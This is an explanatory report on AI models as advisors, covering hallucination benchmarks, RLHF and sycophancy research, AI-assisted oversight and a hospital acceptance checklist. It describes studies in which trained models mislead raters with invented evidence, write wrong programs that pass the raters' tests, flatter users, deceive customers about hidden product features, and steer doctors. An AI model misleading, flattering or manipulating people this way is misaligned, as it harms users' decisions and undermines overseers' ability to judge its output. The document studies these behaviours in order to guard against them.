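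wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore excludes every question the model got right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to the rest.

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

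Astra must have been wrong on between 12% and 21% of all questions. Its accuracy fell between that of Opus 5.5, about 65%, and that of Claude Fable 5.2, 79%, so it did not correctly answer 21% to 35% of questions. The 59% is the share of those questions on which it gave a wrong answer.

The table breaks down all 3,000 questions for the models with enough published figures. Some entries are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate and net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong).

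| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and has fewer left to guess at. Argon is rarely wrong, but it doesn't fully answer about half the questions.

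The best advisor depends on how well the person can do without an answer. Suppose she accepts every answer she gets and works out the rest herself. She would do better with Carbon than with Opus 5.5 if she could get more than about 36% of Carbon's unanswered questions right, assuming she is equally good at those Opus leaves open. To do better with Carbon than with Fable 5.2, she would need to get about 74% right. Fable gives 21 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon but also about seven more wrong ones, so Carbon is also preferable if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good.

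The test is useful evidence of a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know a fact, a tendency that may come partly from training that rewards confident answers. But the test doesn't measure calibration, because a wrong answer counts the same whether the model sounds certain or doubtful. It involves no human decision maker, so it can't show whether people would notice the wrong answers. And a medical advisor would usually have the patient's file and perhaps a search tool, which might reduce guessing or lead to new errors if the model misreads what it finds there.

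The results also depend heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis put the hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, at 50%. OpenAI's launch-day blog post first listed 4.2% for the same model, then 2% later that afternoon (Fortune, 2026). The Artificial Analysis and OpenAI figures are too far apart to describe the same behaviour on the same kind of question.

A hospital can get a more relevant figure by testing the advisor on the hospital's own old cases, with the files and tools it will have in practice and explicit permission to decline. The hospital should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, then check how well its doctors do on the cases the advisor declines. If the doctors tend to get those cases wrong, the hospital needs a specialist or another test for them.

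## How to train and accept a model as an advisor

What a developer rewards in training partly determines how readily a language model guesses, hedges or flatters. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't tell wrong answers from right ones, training favours answers that look right to them, whether or not they are.

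Suppose a program could give our doctor advice in a plain style or a persuasive one. The plain version is right 80% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The persuasive version is right 75% of the time, but raters approve 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Raters approve 78% of the plain version's answers overall and 86% of the persuasive version's, so training on approval would select the less accurate version. The doctor is right 80% of the time without advice, and she may be as easily convinced as the raters. If the persuasive style raises her *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 and her *m* from 0.3 to 0.5, the advice lowers her accuracy by one percentage point instead of raising it by 3.2.

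### Wrong answers that raters accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) looked for this effect in small models. On one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. On the other, it wrote a program. Forty-five people then judged whether the model's output was correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

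| Task | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but raters approved their output more often. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs could pass every test the raters wrote, whereas before training they had typically failed the first. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled raters far less often.

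Researchers often cited this as proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code and found serious faults. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training software cut them to fewer than 500. In 86–88% of cases, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward only how good an argument sounded.

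When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the cut stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that a reward model without the story imitates a rater with no time to read it. That describes some raters accurately, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should also lack the story.

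About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, which weakens the programming result. It doesn't overturn the result, because the critics repeated only one of the three settings and used no human raters. People did misjudge these particular models more often after training, but we can no longer use the experiment to estimate how often properly run RLHF has this effect.

Better evidence of the incentive comes from a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was excessively agreeable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) recounts the company's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had kept the agreeableness in check.

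### What flattery does to judgment and confidence

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with its users or praises them even though criticism would serve them better. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and to repair the relationship.

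Flattery can also mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" and is shown 8, 10, 12 will feel surer, although the example fits both rules. If she assumes that examples are drawn at random from the true rule, and this one is ten times as likely under her rule as under the even-number rule, her confidence should rise from 50% to 91%, and to 99% after a second such example. But if the chatbot chose the examples to fit her guess, they are not evidence that it is right.

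Among participants who saw examples from a list that ignored their guesses, 29.5% found the rule. Among those who used an unmodified GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% did, and confidence in that group rose about as much as in the group whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. A chatbot told to make people feel clever, but not told which examples to choose, did no worse than the unmodified one, with 11.8% of its users finding the rule. So the choice of examples probably mattered more than the compliments. A doctor faces the same risk if she asks a model whether a shadow on a scan could be cancer and it lists only the features that suggest cancer.

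People may not notice that this is happening. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, 24 students fixed faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one of which went along with their misconceptions. The students did worse with the agreeable chatbot, but rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. The agreeable chatbot also gave less accurate answers whenever a student was mistaken, so the experiment can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of bad information.

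None of these comparisons shows harm in the sense used here, because they compare one AI with another or with a neutral source of examples. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group with no chatbot. In the study, 1,500 people each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. They said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to an AI. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and on tasks with a right answer it raised accuracy by 0.12. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed beforehand had expected it to move people further apart.

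A chatbot told to flatter more brought people together less, but it didn't push them further apart than they were with no chatbot. This suggests that a somewhat sycophantic advisor can still be better than none if it supplies facts the person lacked. It would probably be less useful to a specialist who already knows the facts and mainly needs someone to disagree with her.

User ratings are a poor guide for choosing an advisor. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured its accuracy when a user kept pushing a wrong answer. Accuracy was 81.9% for a version told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering version. About 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy or improve an email. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of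 the others, though the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. In a donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated more sycophantic advisors as less manipulative.

Users don't want unlimited flattery. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. A developer who follows user ratings may therefore end up with a moderately agreeable model rather than the most accurate one.

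### Supervising an AI with the help of an AI

As models take on harder work, raters more often have to judge answers they couldn't have produced themselves. Developers can give them an AI assistant that looks for errors, but this puts the rater in the position of our doctor, who has her own view, a recommendation she can't fully check, and the final say. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant, in which case having a person there adds little.

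The rater's position is worse than the doctor's in two respects. Her repeated mistakes become part of what the model learns, while a doctor's mistake affects one patient. Her assistant may also make the same errors as the model she is checking, since the figures given earlier showed a stronger correlation between the errors of two AI models than between those of people and a model. She can't settle the matter by asking the model to reconsider, either. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that corrects itself looks the same from the outside as one that gives in.

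For these reasons, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose complementarity as a goal for oversight in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their raters checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them and individual raters on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote of several raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

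The team then varied what raters saw on the uncertain sentences. When raters saw only the AI's search results and the passages it selected, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that chance could explain. Adding the AI's reasoning, label and confidence raised accuracy to 84% where the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones where it was wrong. Overall, raters clearly benefited only when they saw the search results and passages alone.

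Leaving the uncertain sentences to raters with this evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because many raters had done the task before. In a later round, practised raters without assistance reached 90.3% under the same division of work. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its label and confidence lowered accuracy. An assistant that helps beginners can therefore become harmful as they improve, and a single test at the start would not reveal this.

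### What to reward

A developer could reward the model when its advice is correct, when the user approves of it, or when the user's final decision is correct.

When someone knows the truth, rewarding correct advice is the safest of these options. But it doesn't account for what the person does with the advice. The DeepMind fact-checker did the same research in every condition, yet it helped or misled raters depending on which parts of its output they saw.

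Approval is easy to collect, even on questions with no agreed answer, but training a model on it can go badly wrong, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *RLHS*. They trained shopping chatbots to advise customers who couldn't see the products' features. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome, such as a television that turned out to lack the required resolution. Language models supplied the ratings in training, and 200 people then tried the finished chatbots.

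| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (buying nothing = 0) | −0.16 | +0.43 |

Right after the conversation, customers liked the two chatbots about equally, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference. On average, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. Deception was unusually easy in this setting because the chatbot was the customers' only source of information about the hidden features, but a patient asking about a treatment may be in much the same position.

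Rewarding the model for the person's final decision best matches an advisor's purpose, but it is expensive because each training example needs a person's decision and a known right answer. Simulated users are cheaper but may behave differently from real ones, as Bean and colleagues found with their simulated patients.

This target could also teach a model to steer people. If the program is usually right during training, the easiest way to improve the doctor's decisions is to make her agree with it. The table compares a restrained program (*r* = 0.5, *m* = 0.3) with a pushy one (*r* = 0.9, *m* = 0.8) for a doctor who is right 80% of the time on her own, assuming independent errors.

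| Program's accuracy | Doctor with the restrained program | Doctor with the pushy program |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, in training | 88.3% | 93.9% |
| 60%, after the hospital changes its scanner | 76.4% | 65.2% |

Training would select the pushy program, which is better than the restrained one as long as accuracy stays above about 83%. After the new scanner arrives, the pushy program does four times as much damage as the restrained one. Steering is objectionable even when it works if the doctor believes she is using her own judgment but is responding to pressure. And where the choice depends on a patient's values, the developer would be deciding which choice counts as correct.

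Liang and colleagues' method removes one motive for manipulation. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer bought, not on what the chatbot said, so a false promise brings no reward once the outcome is known. But the method still rewards pressure that leads to a good purchase, so it would not rule out the pushy program.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead rewards an assistant for keeping many options open to the person, without trying to infer her goal. The assistant completes the predictable parts of a text and leaves the important decisions to her. A medical version might fill in the measurements and leave the diagnosis blank. The method is appealing, but it was designed to help people write text and code, and an advisor sometimes has to say that an option is wrong.

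Showing people evidence without a verdict, as DeepMind did, also gives a model less room to steer them, although the model could still choose its evidence selectively. Until someone compares these safeguards directly, I expect the best results from rewarding correct, calibrated answers first, and using people's final decisions only to choose between accurate ways of presenting those answers.

### Can people tell which advisor to trust?

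If people could spot a misleading advisor, the choice of training target would matter less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using tricky two-option questions about science, logic and probability. Participants answered alone, then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth measured how much participants still trusted it.

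When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a previously helpful model 67% of the time and a previously unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, so the unhelpful model's record did not protect them. Flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. The results without feedback are worrying for intelligence analysts, who may wait years to learn whether they were right. Participants also had to decide only whether to trust one advisor, which is easier in some ways than choosing between several.

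One arm of the DeepMind experiment gave raters a choice between two AI arguments about the same sentence, one calling it accurate and the other inaccurate. The debate neither misled nor helped raters, perhaps because it doubled the amount of text and many of them ignored it. The model had no training in arguing both sides.

*Deception Chess*, an amateur project, comes closest to the full problem. It describes a first game in which a player with three human advisors faced the chess program Komodo 12. One advisor was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make him lose. Chess suits this question because a strong engine can score every move afterwards. But one game can't show how often people pick the right advisor. A proper test would need many games, including some in which the same players had no advisors.

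### An acceptance checklist

A hospital can test a trained model even though it can't inspect the training. This list omits customer satisfaction for the reasons above. The thresholds are examples for a doctor who is right 80% of the time when working alone.

1. No net harm on realistic cases. Compare doctors with and without the advisor, and accept it only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a loss larger than the hospital will tolerate. "No significant harm" is too weak a standard, because any small enough test will pass. Ruling out a three-point loss takes about 360 independent readings per group if the advisor really adds 4.9 points, and about 2,800 if it adds nothing. The evidence for running this test is strong, since results vary so much between advisors, but the tolerable loss is a matter of judgment.

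2. A ceiling on bad-advice uptake. Seed errors, have doctors answer first, and measure *m*. By the break-even formula given earlier, if *r* is 0.5, the highest harmless *m* is 0.71 for a program that is right 85% of the time, but only 0.19 if its accuracy falls to 60%. A hospital that wants protection against such a fall should turn down our doctor's 0.3. Experiments show that the way advice is presented can change *m*, but the ceiling itself rests on arithmetic and judgment.

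3. Discrimination on hard cases. Calculate the area under the curve separately for cases that doctors often get wrong, because easy cases can make the overall figure look good. The DeepMind results and the experiment with equally accurate advisors support this check, though neither tested doctors.

4. Abstention. Add cases from which someone has removed the decisive information, and count how often the advisor declines or says what is missing. The models that Chandna and colleagues trained on cut stories gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. No trial shows that passing this check leads to better decisions, so it rests mainly on judgment.

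5. Stable results after an update. Keep a private set of old cases and rerun it whenever the model or its instructions change. Compare the answers case by case, since accuracy can stay at 85% while the errors move to different patients and the doctors' experience of when to trust the program goes out of date. Repeat some cases with a user insisting on a wrong answer. OpenAI's withdrawn update and the range from 8.7% to 81.9% in Naveed and Fain's tests are good evidence that such changes matter. If many answers change, the hospital should also repeat a small version of the test with doctors.

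6. Periodic unaided cases in use. Turn the advisor off for a random 5% of cases and have a second reader check them, so that patients don't bear the cost of the test. At 10,000 scans a year, that gives 500 unaided readings, enough to estimate accuracy to within about 3.5 points. Tell doctors the outcomes, since Jones and colleagues' participants learned whom to trust only with feedback. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether skills decline, but the DeepMind raters outgrew their assistant, and unaided cases would reveal either change. The figure of 5% is a judgment.
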